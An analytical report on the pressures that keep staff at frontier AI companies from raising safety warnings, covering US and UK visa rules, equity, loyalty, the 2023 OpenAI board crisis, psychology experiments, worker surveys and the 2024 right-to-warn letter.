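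The British Skilled Worker visa also depends on an employer. When the job ends, the employer must tell the Home Office, which normally shortens the visa to 60 days. The 60 days start when the Home Office acts, so people often get more time than in the United States. They usually cannot start work for a new sponsor until the Home Office approves another application. But changing sponsor does not restart the years that count towards settlement, the British equivalent of a green card, so workers avoid the setback that leaving before petition approval can cause in the United States. Some researchers hold a Global Talent visa, which does not require an employer.

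Permanent residents of the United States can work for almost anyone, and losing a job does not affect their right to stay. Their employer therefore has no more hold over them than over citizens.

### How many employees depend on a visa

The best public figure on H-1B workers at a frontier AI company is for Anthropic, which had 219 approved between fiscal years 2021 and 2026, according to government data cited by Rahman. That is equal to about 4% of its roughly 5,300 employees.

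The count wrongly includes anyone who has since left the company or obtained a green card. It leaves out everyone on an O-1, an L-1 or a graduate's work permission, and staff in other countries whose visas depend on the company. It probably leaves out more people than it wrongly includes, because a company that recruits leading researchers and recent graduates is likely to use those routes a lot. An equivalent figure for Google would be even harder to interpret, since most of Google's visa holders do not build frontier models.

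Nationality matters too, because it largely determines how long someone waits for a green card. Across all American employers, Indians accounted for 283,772 of the 406,348 H-1B petitions approved in the 2025 fiscal year, about 70%. The share at Anthropic may be quite different.

Suppose that three times as many Anthropic employees depend on a temporary visa as the H-1B count suggests, or about one in eight. If three employees know about a dangerous test result, and visa holders are spread evenly through the company, the chance that all three depend on a visa is about one in 500, and the chance that at least one does is about a third. On these assumptions, visas would rarely put pressure on everyone who knew about a problem, but would often put pressure on at least one of them. But visa holders are probably more common in research than in sales. On a team where half the staff depended on visas,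 the chance that all three employees who knew did would be one in eight.

A company could settle the question, without identifying anyone, by publishing the share of its safety and research staff who need its sponsorship to stay in the country.

### Rules in dispute in December 2026

President Trump signed a proclamation on 19 September 2025 that required a $100,000 payment with any new H-1B petition for a worker outside the United States (University of Hawaii at Manoa, *Presidential Proclamation*, 2025). Employers had previously paid several thousand dollars in government fees. In June 2026, Judge Leo Sorokin ruled for 20 states that had challenged the charge (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). On 24 July, an appeals court refused to halt his ruling (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026).

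Trump nevertheless extended the H-1B payment requirement in September, to 21 September 2027. WashU's guidance for foreign staff and students, *h1b proclamation*, describes the payment as still blocked while the litigation continues. A second judge, Haywood Gilliam, blocked it on 30 September, and Ramesh reported the next day that the government was not collecting it.

The administration is also trying to create a permanent charge through ordinary rule-making. In August 2026, the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed charging $103,265 for every petition that counts towards the annual limit. Because the department is following the formal procedure this time, a legal challenge would need different grounds from those on which Gilliam blocked the earlier charge.

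Neither charge would normally apply when an H-1B holder moves from one American company to another, because the worker is already in the country and the government has already counted them towards the limit. The proposed fee would mainly affect people who need their first H-1B, such as recent graduates and dismissed L-1 holders. A frontier AI company could easily afford $103,265, but many start-ups could not, so a young researcher who had fallen out with the large companies would have fewer potential employers. Universities and some nonprofit research organisations could still hire them, because those employers' petitions do not count towards the limit.

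A proposal to abolish the 60-day grace period matters much more to employees who fear dismissal. DHS published it on 11 September 2026 and took comments until 10 November, according to NoticeWatch's *Eliminating the Discretionary 60-Day Grace Period* (2026). It would cover people on H-1B, O-1 and L-1 visas and their families. DHS argues that the grace period "disconnects the alien's lawful status from the very basis of eligibility" for the visa, as quoted in IANS's *US proposes end to H-1B job-loss grace* (2026). DHS also presumes that employers would either hire equally qualified Americans or petition for foreign workers again, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration proposes axing grace period for H-1B visa holders* (2026). The 60 days still apply unless DHS makes the proposal final.

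Without them, even a researcher who could find a job within days might have to leave. Shen expects that many workers would immediately apply for visitor status to avoid being in the country illegally. The government would have to approve that application before it could decide on a new employer's petition, so the new job would have to wait for both. The Chamber of Commerce represents companies that want easy access to foreign staff, so it has an interest in stressing the harm. But DHS itself acknowledges that some workers would lose income and some might face deportation proceedings.

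If a higher court revived the $100,000 charge, ending the grace period would make the charge matter more. A researcher who had gone abroad after being dismissed might need a new petition from there, the kind the charge targeted.

Ending the 60-day grace period would also give employees a reason to change jobs before speaking. An H-1B holder who arranges a new job before resigning can transfer without using the grace period, so ending it would hurt people dismissed without notice far more than people who plan their departure. A visa holder worried about safety might therefore move to another company before raising the problem. By then they would have lost access to the evidence, and the dangerous model might already be on sale.

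Staying in the same job may also become less secure. US Citizenship and Immigration Services, the DHS agency that decides petitions, wants to drop a rule telling it to defer to its earlier approvals when employers ask to extend a worker's visa, according to Law360's *Feds Propose More Scrutiny For Visa Extension Petitions*. Each extension would then depend more on how well the company presented the case, which would give an employee with an upcoming renewal another reason to stay on good terms with the people preparing it.

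### Pressure from the government

Employers can put pressure on visa holders through the threat of dismissal. The government also has power over visa holders, and could use it even if the company welcomed the warning.

In an October 2026 filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that its dealings with policymakers and its public statements on AI regulation and safety could expose it to more government scrutiny, including "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". Rahman, who quotes the filing, reports no case of this happening. Companies about to sell shares list many unlikely risks, partly because investors might sue over one they left out.

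Anthropic had particular reasons to worry. In February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to drop restrictions on some military uses. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for organisations in hostile countries. Anthropic sued, calling the government's actions unlawful. An administration that took these steps against the company might conceivably act against its foreign staff.

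Fear of the employer and fear of the government discourage different warnings. A researcher who thinks Anthropic is hiding a bad test result has reason to fear Anthropic, while a government hostile to the company might welcome the disclosure. A researcher who publicly calls for strict regulation of the whole industry may have managers' support but worry about the administration. Fear of the government should have almost no effect on confidential warnings to a manager, since officials would not normally learn of them.

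Rahman notes that since 2025 the State Department has also reviewed the online presence of all H-1B applicants and their H-4 dependants, and instructed them to make their social media profiles public. The stated purpose is to identify people who are not eligible to enter, including possible threats to national security. Criticising an AI company is not obviously grounds for refusal, but a researcher who has posted that their employer's models could kill everyone may not want to rely on a consular officer's judgment. The checks apply to people seeking a visa, so someone already in the country can put them off by not travelling abroad, unless a dismissal forces them to leave.

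A manager may pass on the government's pressure with good intentions. For example, a manager might advise a colleague on an H-1B not to sign a public letter until their green card comes through. The advice could be sincere, and it could also suit the company. The employee can't easily tell which motive is behind it, and may follow it either way.

Permanent residents could help to separate the effect of depending on an employer from the effect of fearing the government. They do not need an employer to stay in the country, but officials can still question them at the border and must approve any application for citizenship. If they sign public warnings about as often as citizens do, and H-1B holders sign much less often, dependence on the employer is the more likely explanation. If permanent residents are as reluctant as H-1B holders, fear of the government probably matters more. The comparison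 would have to account for age and seniority, since permanent residents have usually been in the industry longer.

### How easily researchers find another sponsor

A 60-day deadline may not worry a sought-after AI researcher much, since companies that compete hard for staff can afford good immigration lawyers.

Data from the technology layoffs of early 2023 support this view. Zweig (2023), in *90% of laid-off H-1B visa holders were able to find new work*, reports that over 90% of laid-off H-1B holders found new work that met the visa's conditions, and that they found it 10 days faster than native workers did. The figures come from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company that Zweig runs. The article is a comment piece and does not explain how the company identified visa holders in publicly available data. The estimate could well be too high if people who left the country were harder to trace.

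Frontier AI researchers should find new jobs more easily than the average technology worker. But most of the people in Zweig's data had lost their jobs in mass layoffs, which are weak evidence about any one person. A researcher whose employer has publicly accused them of a breach of trust has to explain the accusation to every interviewer, and may also be blacklisted. The damage to their reputation makes it harder to find a new job before the visa deadline.

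The speed of the job search also partly reflects the pressure on visa holders. Zweig attributes it largely to their being more willing to move to another state, because they had so much at stake. They were less free to change roles, since the new job had to fit their specialist training. Only 49% did so after the layoffs, compared with 67% of other workers. This restriction did little harm in 2023 because many companies outside the technology industry needed programmers. Far fewer employers need someone who studies whether a model is deceiving its developers, so a safety researcher might have to take an ordinary machine learning job to meet the deadline.

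Hiring has also slowed since then, according to Outlook Business, with companies in 2026 more cautious about taking on staff as they reorganise around AI. AI researchers are probably the least affected, because the same reorganisation increases demand for them.

Even if the 90% figure applied exactly, a visa holder would face up to a one in ten chance of not finding qualifying work. Many people would be reluctant to take a 10% risk of having to move their family abroad over a worry that might be mistaken. Others would mind less. In a poll on Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, nearly half of Indian professionals in the United States said they would consider returning to India if they lost their jobs.

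The objection is therefore convincing for well-known researchers, particularly those with an O-1 or a green card petition they filed themselves. It is much weaker for a junior engineer who has no publications and whose company petition is still awaiting approval. It would weaken for everyone if DHS abolished the grace period, because being able to find a job in three weeks is little help to someone who has to leave at once.

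### Whether a visa has kept anyone quiet

The argument that visas discourage warnings is based on the visa rules and on what a sensible person would do under them. There is no documented case of an AI researcher staying silent because of a visa.

Such a case would be unusually hard to document while the person still held the visa. They would have to say publicly that they knew of a danger and kept quiet about it, while still relying on the employer they were accusing. People who have since become permanent residents or citizens, or who have moved to a country where they need no sponsor, should find it easier to speak. Frontier AI companies have employed foreign researchers long enough that there must be many such people. If an interviewer asked fifty of them and none remembered holding back because of a visa, the pressure would probably be weaker than one would expect from the visa rules.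 Several detailed accounts that former colleagues could confirm would be the first direct evidence of this pressure.

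## Loyalty to colleagues and belief in the company's purpose

An employee who has permanent residence, has already sold their shares and has a job offer from a competitor may still decide not to warn. Colleagues often become friends, and many people joined a frontier AI company because they believed in its purpose. People call both of these loyalty, a word that covers at least four different things, some of which can be good reasons for keeping quiet.

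### Four things called loyalty

Attachment to teammates is the most familiar form of loyalty. If a newspaper reports that a company misdescribed a safety test, everyone who worked on the model may miss a promotion or spend years explaining the episode to interviewers, even if they had nothing to do with the test. The employee who could warn knows these people personally but has probably never met anyone the model might hurt.

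Group pressure works even on employees who dislike their colleagues, because they want to avoid an argument or a reputation for letting everybody down. The fear is realistic. The psychologists Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015) note that people who took part in questionable behaviour often denigrate those who speak out against it. A truly anonymous channel should remove most of this pressure, but it would not help someone who cannot bear to harm friends, because a scandal would hurt those friends even if nobody knew who had spoken out.

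Some employees believe their company is the most responsible one in a race that will continue with or without it. Jacob Coxon described Anthropic's staff this way when he resigned. If they are right, a scandal that slows their company could put a more reckless competitor in front.

Others think they do more good by staying on good terms with managers and influencing decisions from inside. An employee who considers the company the worst in the industry might even have the strongest reason to stay, provided that managers listen.

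Employees can roughly distinguish a reason for silence from a mere pressure by asking whether it is relevant to how much harm the company's AI will do. Colleagues' disapproval is not relevant, so it is not a reason for silence, but their opinions can be if they have examined the evidence themselves and concluded that the danger is small. Harm to teammates also matters, but little compared with a serious risk to many lives, and it is a better argument for warning discreetly than for staying silent.

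Believing that one's company is the most responsible can be a sound reason not to give a warning, but only if the warning would set the company back relative to its rivals. Telling a manager about a bad test result does not do that. The belief also needs more checking than most, because it suits the people who hold it. After leaving OpenAI, Daniel Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that what counts as a reasonable view at a company depends on what the majority thinks and on staff incentives, so it is unsurprising that companies conclude that humanity would benefit if they won. An incentive to believe something does not make it false, but only one company can be the most responsible, so if staff at three companies each believe it of their own, the staff of at least two are wrong.

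### A seat in launch decisions

The argument for keeping influence inside the company is harder to judge. Suppose a safety researcher sits on the committee that decides whether a model is ready to launch. A test has gone badly, the committee wants to launch anyway, and the researcher expects to lose the seat if they object forcefully.

Suppose objecting has a 40% chance of getting the problem fixed. If the researcher stays quiet, they will keep the seat for ten more launches. Two of those launches will have an equally serious problem, and the researcher will have a 30% chance of getting each one fixed. On average, staying quiet would fix 0.6 problems and objecting would fix 0.4, so staying quiet looks right.

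But the argument for waiting assumes the researcher can object twice later without losing the seat. If objecting always means losing the seat, the researcher can object only once, and a 40% chance of success today is better than a 30% chance next year. The researcher may also never object, because the same argument will apply at every launch.

Waiting to object makes sense if a researcher expects to become more influential, or expects a much more dangerous model later. People who fear that future AI could kill everyone do expect a more dangerous model, so the most worried researchers may find the argument for staying quiet today most persuasive. They could avoid waiting forever by writing down in advance which test result would make them object, and showing it to someone they trust.

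It also matters where the researcher stays quiet. One who objects in a meeting, loses the argument and does not go to the press has already warned people who could act. Keeping the dispute inside the company may then be reasonable, particularly if earlier objections have delayed or changed a launch. A researcher who says nothing even in the meeting is protecting influence without using it, and has little influence to protect if keeping a seat there depends on never objecting.

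Kokotajlo's account gives some support to both sides. He told Goldman that he had probably made a positive difference at OpenAI but regretted not leaving earlier. He estimated that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained in August 2024, and described those focused on it as "increasingly marginalized". Each person who stayed was harder to replace, but may also have had less influence to preserve. A few months earlier, Fortune (2024) reported that dozens of OpenAI employees still worked on safety, and asked whether they shared their departed colleagues' concerns and felt able to say so.

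### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". It gave no details. The directors who made the decision were Ilya Sutskever, who was also OpenAI's chief scientist, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned the same day, and three senior researchers followed.

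Two days later, the board told staff that Altman would not return and appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then announced it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group. AIPressRoom's *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*, a repost of a Wired article, says some employees stayed up all night debating what to do.

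In a letter to the board, OpenAI employees called the directors incompetent, complained that they had given no evidence for their allegations against Altman, and threatened to leave for Microsoft "imminently" unless the whole board resigned, according to Fortune (2023). They also wanted Altman and Brockman back. Microsoft had assured them that it had a job for every OpenAI employee.

The signatures came in within a day. The Information's *OpenAI’s PR Challenge* timestamps the news of Microsoft's hiring of Sam Altman at 12:17 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 20 November and its report of the letter at 6:49 a.m. The letter mentions Microsoft's new subsidiary, so staff probably finished it between those times. Early that day, Reuters' *OpenAI staff threaten to quit unless board resigns* (2023) reported about 500 signatories, roughly two-thirds of the company. Zahn (2023), in *Sam Altman hired by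 Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit*, reported nearly 600. By 3:43 p.m. Pacific time, the count had passed 700, according to Jones (2023), in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) puts the total at the end of Monday at 747 of 770 employees, or 97%, though a count of 745 was also widely reported.

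Sutskever was among them. He had helped dismiss Altman on Friday, but by Monday he was threatening to resign unless the board, including himself, stepped down. He said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

The crisis also endangered employees' sale of shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The sale was due to close in early December. Fortune (2023) reported that the buyers had not yet wired the money and that the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman. According to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*, some investors were considering writing their holdings down to zero, apparently to put pressure on the board.

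Altman was back in charge by 22 November. Of the four directors who had removed him, only D'Angelo kept a seat. The share sale eventually went ahead.

### Money, loyalty, group pressure or disagreement

Four explanations for the letter make partly different predictions.

| Explanation | What one would expect | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Money | People with the most to sell sign first, and few really want to join Microsoft | Reports that the threat was a bluff, but no list of signatories by shareholding |
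| Loyalty to Altman and colleagues | Close colleagues resign without waiting for the others | Brockman and three researchers left at once |
| Group pressure | Support is lower in private than in public, and late signatories are less convinced | Reports that some felt pushed to sign, but no secret vote |
| Honest disagreement with the board | Staff object to how the board acted, and some relent if it explains itself | A complaint about missing evidence, and no detailed explanation from the board until months later |

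The evidence that money was a motive is fairly good. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* interprets the revolt as a preference for working at a conventional start-up whose commercial prospects would make staff equity worth millions. In December 2023, Business Insider reported that current and former employees had never wanted to work for Microsoft. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), which summarises that report, gives the potential financial losses as one reason and Microsoft's bureaucracy as another. If the threat was a bluff, signing the letter was a way to try to rescue the share sale at little risk. The risk was even less because rivals were courting OpenAI's staff, including people on visas, so a signatory whose bluff failed would probably still have found work.

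Employees who had joined too recently to have anything to sell had less financial reason to sign. They had reason to care about the value of their unvested equity, but not about a December deadline. Comparing how quickly they signed with how quickly employees who could sell signed would show how much the sale mattered. OpenAI could do this from its own records if someone recorded the order of the signatures.

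Loyalty to Altman best explains why some people resigned on the first day, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job. But they too may have expected to benefit from leaving. Brockman told Farnam Street about designing a backup company called "Phoenix" at Altman's house the next morning. The other 700 or so were reluctant to follow Altman to Microsoft, which suggests they were more loyal to OpenAI as it had been, or to each other, than to him.

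The evidence of group pressure is weaker. Wccftech, which also summarizes the Business Insider article, says that some employees felt pressure to sign. Toner said in May 2024 that staff had seen only two options, bringing Altman back or watching the company collapse, and that many were afraid to oppose him because they had seen him retaliate against others (reported in techyes' *Openai helen toner explains why sam altman was fired*). Toner has an obvious interest in an explanation other than 97% of the staff rejecting the board's decision, but as a director who had heard complaints from executives, she was also well placed to know.

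Such pressure could have grown during the day as the number of employees who had not signed fell. About 270 had not signed when the count stood at 500, but only 23 were left by the end of Monday, and anyone with a staff list could work out who they were. Altman's return was by then quite likely, and few people want to be known as one of the few who did not ask for their boss to come back. However, some people probably signed late only because they had been asleep.

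The signatories may have sincerely disagreed with the board. It had removed a successful chief executive without giving staff a reason they could check, and an employee could think this incompetent without having any opinion on whether Altman had lied. Toner explained the decision publicly six months later, in remarks quoted by Fortune (2024), accusing Altman of withholding information for years and "in some cases outright lying to the board", which had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. Staff had not heard this in November 2023. A law firm's investigation later found that Altman's behaviour "did not mandate removal", which gives the signatories some support.

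These explanations are hard to separate because they reinforce one another. Someone whose shares are about to become worthless will find it easy to believe that the directors are incompetent, and will believe it more firmly when everyone around them agrees. Most likely, anger at the board and fear for the company produced a large majority, and group pressure helped turn it into near unanimity. Large groups thinking independently seldom reach 97% agreement on a disputed question in a day. We cannot tell from the record how many would have signed in a secret ballot, but a confidential survey of former employees might still find out.

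### What the letter can show about warnings

The signatories were supporting a chief executive. Nobody had asked them to conceal a dangerous model, and most knew nothing of the evidence the board had seen, so the letter does not show 747 people suppressing a warning. It even counts against the idea that AI company employees are generally timid, since the signatories publicly told their own board that it was unfit to run the company.

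When they did so, however, their former chief executive, the company's largest investor and nearly all of their colleagues were on their side. An employee who warns that a launch is unsafe will usually have none of this support. The letter shows how quickly staff can unite when their interests and friendships align, and someone who has watched that happen may be less willing to oppose united colleagues alone. It does not show that staff would unite to hide a danger. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI employees signed a call for slower development, which was not in the company's commercial interest.

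The crisis is more directly relevant to people who had raised concerns with the board. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that Sutskever and others had compiled about 70 pages of documents for the directors, alleging that Altman had misled them and senior managers, particularly about safety. The directors had the power to act on this warning and fired Altman, but within five days they had agreed to reinstate him. Any employee who later thought of taking a safety concern to OpenAI's board had reason to wonder whether it could do anything.

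Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had refused to sign the letter and later lost his job, did take a concern to the board. According to thezvi's summary of his account, he wrote a memo about weak cybersecurity, got no response from the company, and shared the memo with directors after a serious security incident. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* adds that human resources gave him a formal warning and the company questioned him about his team's "loyalty to the company". OpenAI said that he had shared a document containing sensitive information, which he denies. If his account is accurate, the company also demanded the loyalty that staff felt.

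### Experiments on fairness and loyalty

Experiments can separate loyalty from financial motives, which the events of November 2023 cannot, because participants have no shares to lose. *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) reports five studies of people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. It proposes that whether people report wrongdoing depends partly on how they weigh fairness, which encourages reporting, against loyalty, which discourages it.

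They first measured how far 83 people valued fairness over loyalty. These people also rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to report each of seven offences, from taking $1 out of a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. Those who favoured fairness were more willing to report, but the correlation was only 0.28, so the preference accounted for about 8% of the variation between people. Average willingness fell from 5.32 when the offender was a stranger to 4.48 for a close friend and 4.27 for a family member.

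A correlation does not show that loyalty causes silence, so Waytz and colleagues tried to change people's priorities in their next two studies. In the first, they randomly assigned 142 people to write short essays on why it is more important to be just than loyal, or the reverse. Those who argued for justice then scored 4.98 on willingness to report, against 4.47 for those who argued for loyalty. The researchers repeated the experiment with 151 people, presenting the essays and the questions as separate studies to disguise the purpose, and found a smaller gap, 4.67 against 4.30.

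Most of the difference was in willingness to report people close to the participant. In the earlier of the two experiments, the essays moved willingness to report a family member from 3.56 to 4.44. Willingness to report a stranger moved only from 5.37 to 5.48, a difference that could easily be chance. If the pattern carries over to work, loyalty should discourage an employee from reporting a friend on the same team much more than from reporting an executive they have never met.

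Another 135 people recalled a real occasion when someone they knew had done wrong. Those who had reported it rated fairness as a motive at 7.98 out of 10 and loyalty at 4.72. Those who had not reported it rated fairness at 4.51 and loyalty at 7.55. This is the weakest of the five studies, because people explain their past choices in flattering ways, and loyalty is a more flattering reason for staying silent than fear.

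The last experiment came closest to measuring real behaviour. In it, 157 people wrote about either fairness or loyalty among fellow workers. They then saw a bad piece of work attributed to a fictitious previous participant, and could recommend barring that person from future studies. The fairness group scored 4.36 on a combined measure of reporting, and the loyalty group scored 3.72. Six people voiced suspicion about the set-up, but leaving them out did not change the result.

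These effects are modest, around half a point on a seven-point scale, and participants lost nothing by reporting. They reported individuals for ordinary offences, whereas an AI researcher might have to report an employer over a danger that breaks no law and may never occur. In a newspaper article about the research, Waytz and colleagues cautioned that a five-minute writing task would not make government contractors leak secrets. The experiments make it plausible that loyalty discourages some reports, but they do not show how strong that effect is compared with the prospect of losing several million dollars in shares.

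A follow-up by the same three psychologists suggests that people underrate loyalty. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* reports that participants consistently predicted poorly how much loyalty and concern for others mattered to decisions about reporting, and expected organisational factors to matter far more than they did. AI company employees asked what would stop them from warning may therefore talk about lawyers and managers but not mention loyalty to their friends.

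Loyalty can also lead people to speak. Waytz and colleagues suggest presenting whistleblowing as a "larger loyalty" to society, and van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that the decision to report often involves conflicting loyalties. They find that the decision depends partly on how abstractly the employee thinks about the situation, and suggest that reminding people of the wider groups they belong to may make reporting easier. Frontier AI companies are unusual in telling recruits that the work is for the benefit of humanity. Employees who take this seriously may feel that keeping quiet about a dangerous model would be disloyal, or they may keep quiet to protect a company they believe in.

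## What surveys, interviews and open letters show

Nobody keeps a record of the warnings that employees decide not to give. Anyone who wants to know how common withheld warnings are has to ask employees, or look at which open letters they are willing to sign.

An outsider can't tell from the number of public warnings how many employees were afraid to speak. Suppose ten of a company's 1,000 employees have publicly warned about safety in the past year. Those ten may be the only ones who saw anything worrying. Or 100 may have seen something, and the other 90 either kept quiet for fear of losing their shares or visas, or told a manager, who fixed the problem.

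The ten who spoke are also a poor guide to the rest. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Jacob Coxon, who gave up his Anthropic equity when he resigned in September 2026, was leaving the AI industry. He therefore didn't have to worry about offending a future AI employer, and his willingness to speak is weak evidence about whether a colleague who hopes to stay in the field for another 20 years would do the same.

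Most of the evidence so far mixes people who had seen something they thought dangerous with everyone else. A good survey would first find those people, then ask how many of them told anyone and why the rest did not.

### The Movchan survey

Movchan Agency, a commercial agency, published a survey of AI workers in October 2026. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports that 82% of those surveyed had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky. For 54%, this had happened more than once. When Movchan asked why, 42% named fear of being blacklisted and 40% fear of losing equity or vesting.

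The "AI workers" surveyed may not be staff at frontier AI companies, although their answers closely match the pressures those staff face. The term could include a programmer who adds a chatbot to a bank's website. The 40% who feared for their equity presumably had some, which suggests that many respondents worked at technology companies, but not necessarily at frontier AI companies.

The reliability of the 82% figure depends on how many people Movchan surveyed and how it recruited them. People who volunteer for a survey about keeping quiet are more likely than others to have relevant experiences to report, and an agency gets more publicity from an alarming result. The figure may still be right, but applying it to OpenAI or Anthropic would require a sample drawn from those companies.

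The question was also broad. An engineer who said nothing about a sales presentation they thought exaggerated a product's accuracy would count towards the 82%, as would someone who hid a dangerous test result. Milder concerns are probably common, since nearly a quarter of respondents thought their company overstated what its AI could do.

As Mousicos describes it, the figure includes anyone who had ever kept quiet in this way. Someone who holds back in only one meeting out of 100 has an 82% chance of having done so at least once after about 170 meetings, and many people attend that many in a year. If everyone held back rarely and at random, at a rate that led 82% to do so at least once, about 51% would have done so two or more times, close to the survey's 54%, and the average would be 1.7 times per person. The survey is therefore compatible with workplaces where people usually speak up, but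 also with ones where they stay quiet about the few things that matter most.

The reasons people gave may be more useful than the headline. If the percentages refer to those who had kept quiet, the two fears together account for 82% of them if nobody named both, but only 42% if everyone who feared for their equity also feared blacklisting. Between 18% and 58% therefore gave neither reason. They may have been worried about visas, loyal to colleagues, or convinced that nobody would listen. The difference between 42% and 40% is too small to show which fear is more common, even in a survey of 1,000 people.

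In the survey, some people who work in AI evidently give fear of blacklisting and of losing equity as their own reasons for silence, which suggests that outsiders are not the only ones who worry about these risks. The survey cannot show how common such silence is at the frontier companies.

### What insiders have told interviewers

There is better evidence that frontier staff had concerns to raise. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) covered a government-commissioned report which found that workers at some of the leading AI companies had significant concerns about the safety of their work. One of the report's co-authors described the level of concern as "difficult to overstate". This counts against the simplest innocent explanation for silence, that employees saw no cause for alarm, although a worry shared with a researcher may be too vague to report.

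The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI, has interviewed current and former employees of frontier companies about what would happen if they reported something. AIWI's campaign post *Call on AI Companies* summarises the answers. Many employees did not know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing or would make their working lives harder. One interviewee expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal.

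If that expectation is typical, a count of dismissals would miss most of what employees fear. A company could truthfully say that it had never fired anyone for raising a concern while its staff still believed they would lose interesting work if they raised one. But the interviewee was only predicting how managers would react, and people can be wrong about that.

Another interviewee was not well informed about the company's whistleblowing procedures and found it "uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Asking a manager how to report misconduct suggests that the employee has something to report. Employees can avoid asking only if the policy is already available to everyone. When AIWI wrote, only OpenAI, of the six companies it examined, had published its policy, and it did so only after the public dispute over its exit agreements. Staff at the other five could presumably find the policy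 on an internal site, but they might wonder whether the company logged who had opened it.

AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed, and people who agree to talk to a whistleblower organisation are probably more worried than their colleagues. Every insider AIWI spoke to wanted companies to publish their policies, but this may only mean that like-minded people came forward. AIWI also has a reason to stress the problems, because it is campaigning for better protections. It acknowledges, however, that it had an "okay" impression of the system in at least one company.

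The post also reports that three-quarters of the people who received whistleblower awards from the US securities regulator had first tried to raise the problem inside their organisation. The share is probably higher among all employees who notice a problem, because those whose managers fixed it would have had no reason to go to the regulator. AIWI expects a similar pattern at frontier AI companies, since research depends on open discussion. If so, public letters and resignations are a small and unusual sample of the warnings that staff give.

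Worried people also carry on as before for reasons other than fear. Qureshi describes long, off-the-record interviews in which frontier researchers acknowledged the risks of AI. Almost all of them had no idea what advice to give an ordinary 17-year-old, and they expected mass job losses, but they kept building. These researchers had little to fear from the interviewer, and they disclosed unease rather than a hidden danger. An employee who has accepted the risk, or who thinks someone else would do the work if they stopped, would be no more likely to warn if their shares and visa were safe.

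### A survey designed for frontier staff

AIWI has also developed an anonymous survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. The survey is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers whether staff know of concerns that someone could raise, what stops people from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and which channels people would use. AIWI plans to publish a report on the results.

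AIWI's survey is much closer to what is needed because it asks AI company employees about both their concerns and the barriers to raising them. But it is hard to check that anonymous respondents work at these companies. AIWI plans to recruit through routes that give some assurance of who is answering, include simple questions that only an insider could answer, and remove contradictory responses afterwards.

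The survey page also promises that no metadata will be collected, but says elsewhere that "metadata on survey completion" will be monitored to detect impostors. The two statements may not conflict if the metadata consists only of things like how long someone took to finish. But a frightened employee who notices both may close the page, and the survey would then understate fear. People with a grievance are more likely to take part, which would push the result the other way, and nobody can say in advance which effect would be larger.

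A technique called randomised response could help survey employees who are afraid to answer truthfully. Asked whether they have kept quiet about a danger, each person privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 60% of all answers are "yes", about 50 percentage points come from the coin. The other ten come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20% of staff have kept quiet. No individual "yes" would show that the person had kept quiet, even to someone who obtained the raw data. But the coin adds noise, so the survey would need many more respondents to be as precise as a direct one, and they would have to understand and trust the procedure.

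### The 2024 letter on a right to warn

Statements people sign in public are easier to check than what they tell an interviewer. Signing may also harm them more, depending on what the statement says and whether their employer approves.

The June 2024 letter on a right to warn grew out of the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements. According to AIWI, Daniel Kokotajlo's account of refusing to sign one, which put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk, started the conversations that brought the group together. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the 13 signatories asked AI companies to commit to four things:

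1. not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other vested benefits;
2. to provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
3. to support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets and other intellectual property;
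4. not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last request is the most contentious, because disclosing confidential information can itself be dangerous. A test report that explains how a model helped to design a weapon might be useful to someone who wants to build one. The employee also decides alone whether the other processes have failed, and cannot take the information back if that judgment is wrong. A company that expected such disclosures might show sensitive results to fewer people, which would leave fewer people able to warn.

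The signatories anticipated part of this objection. They accepted that people should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and that anyone with a concern should first use an anonymous process once an adequate one exists. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to go to the public. The objection is strong when employees publish technical details but much weaker when they publish only a conclusion. An employee could reveal that a model had failed a safety test and that the company planned to release it anyway, without explaining how to repeat the failure.

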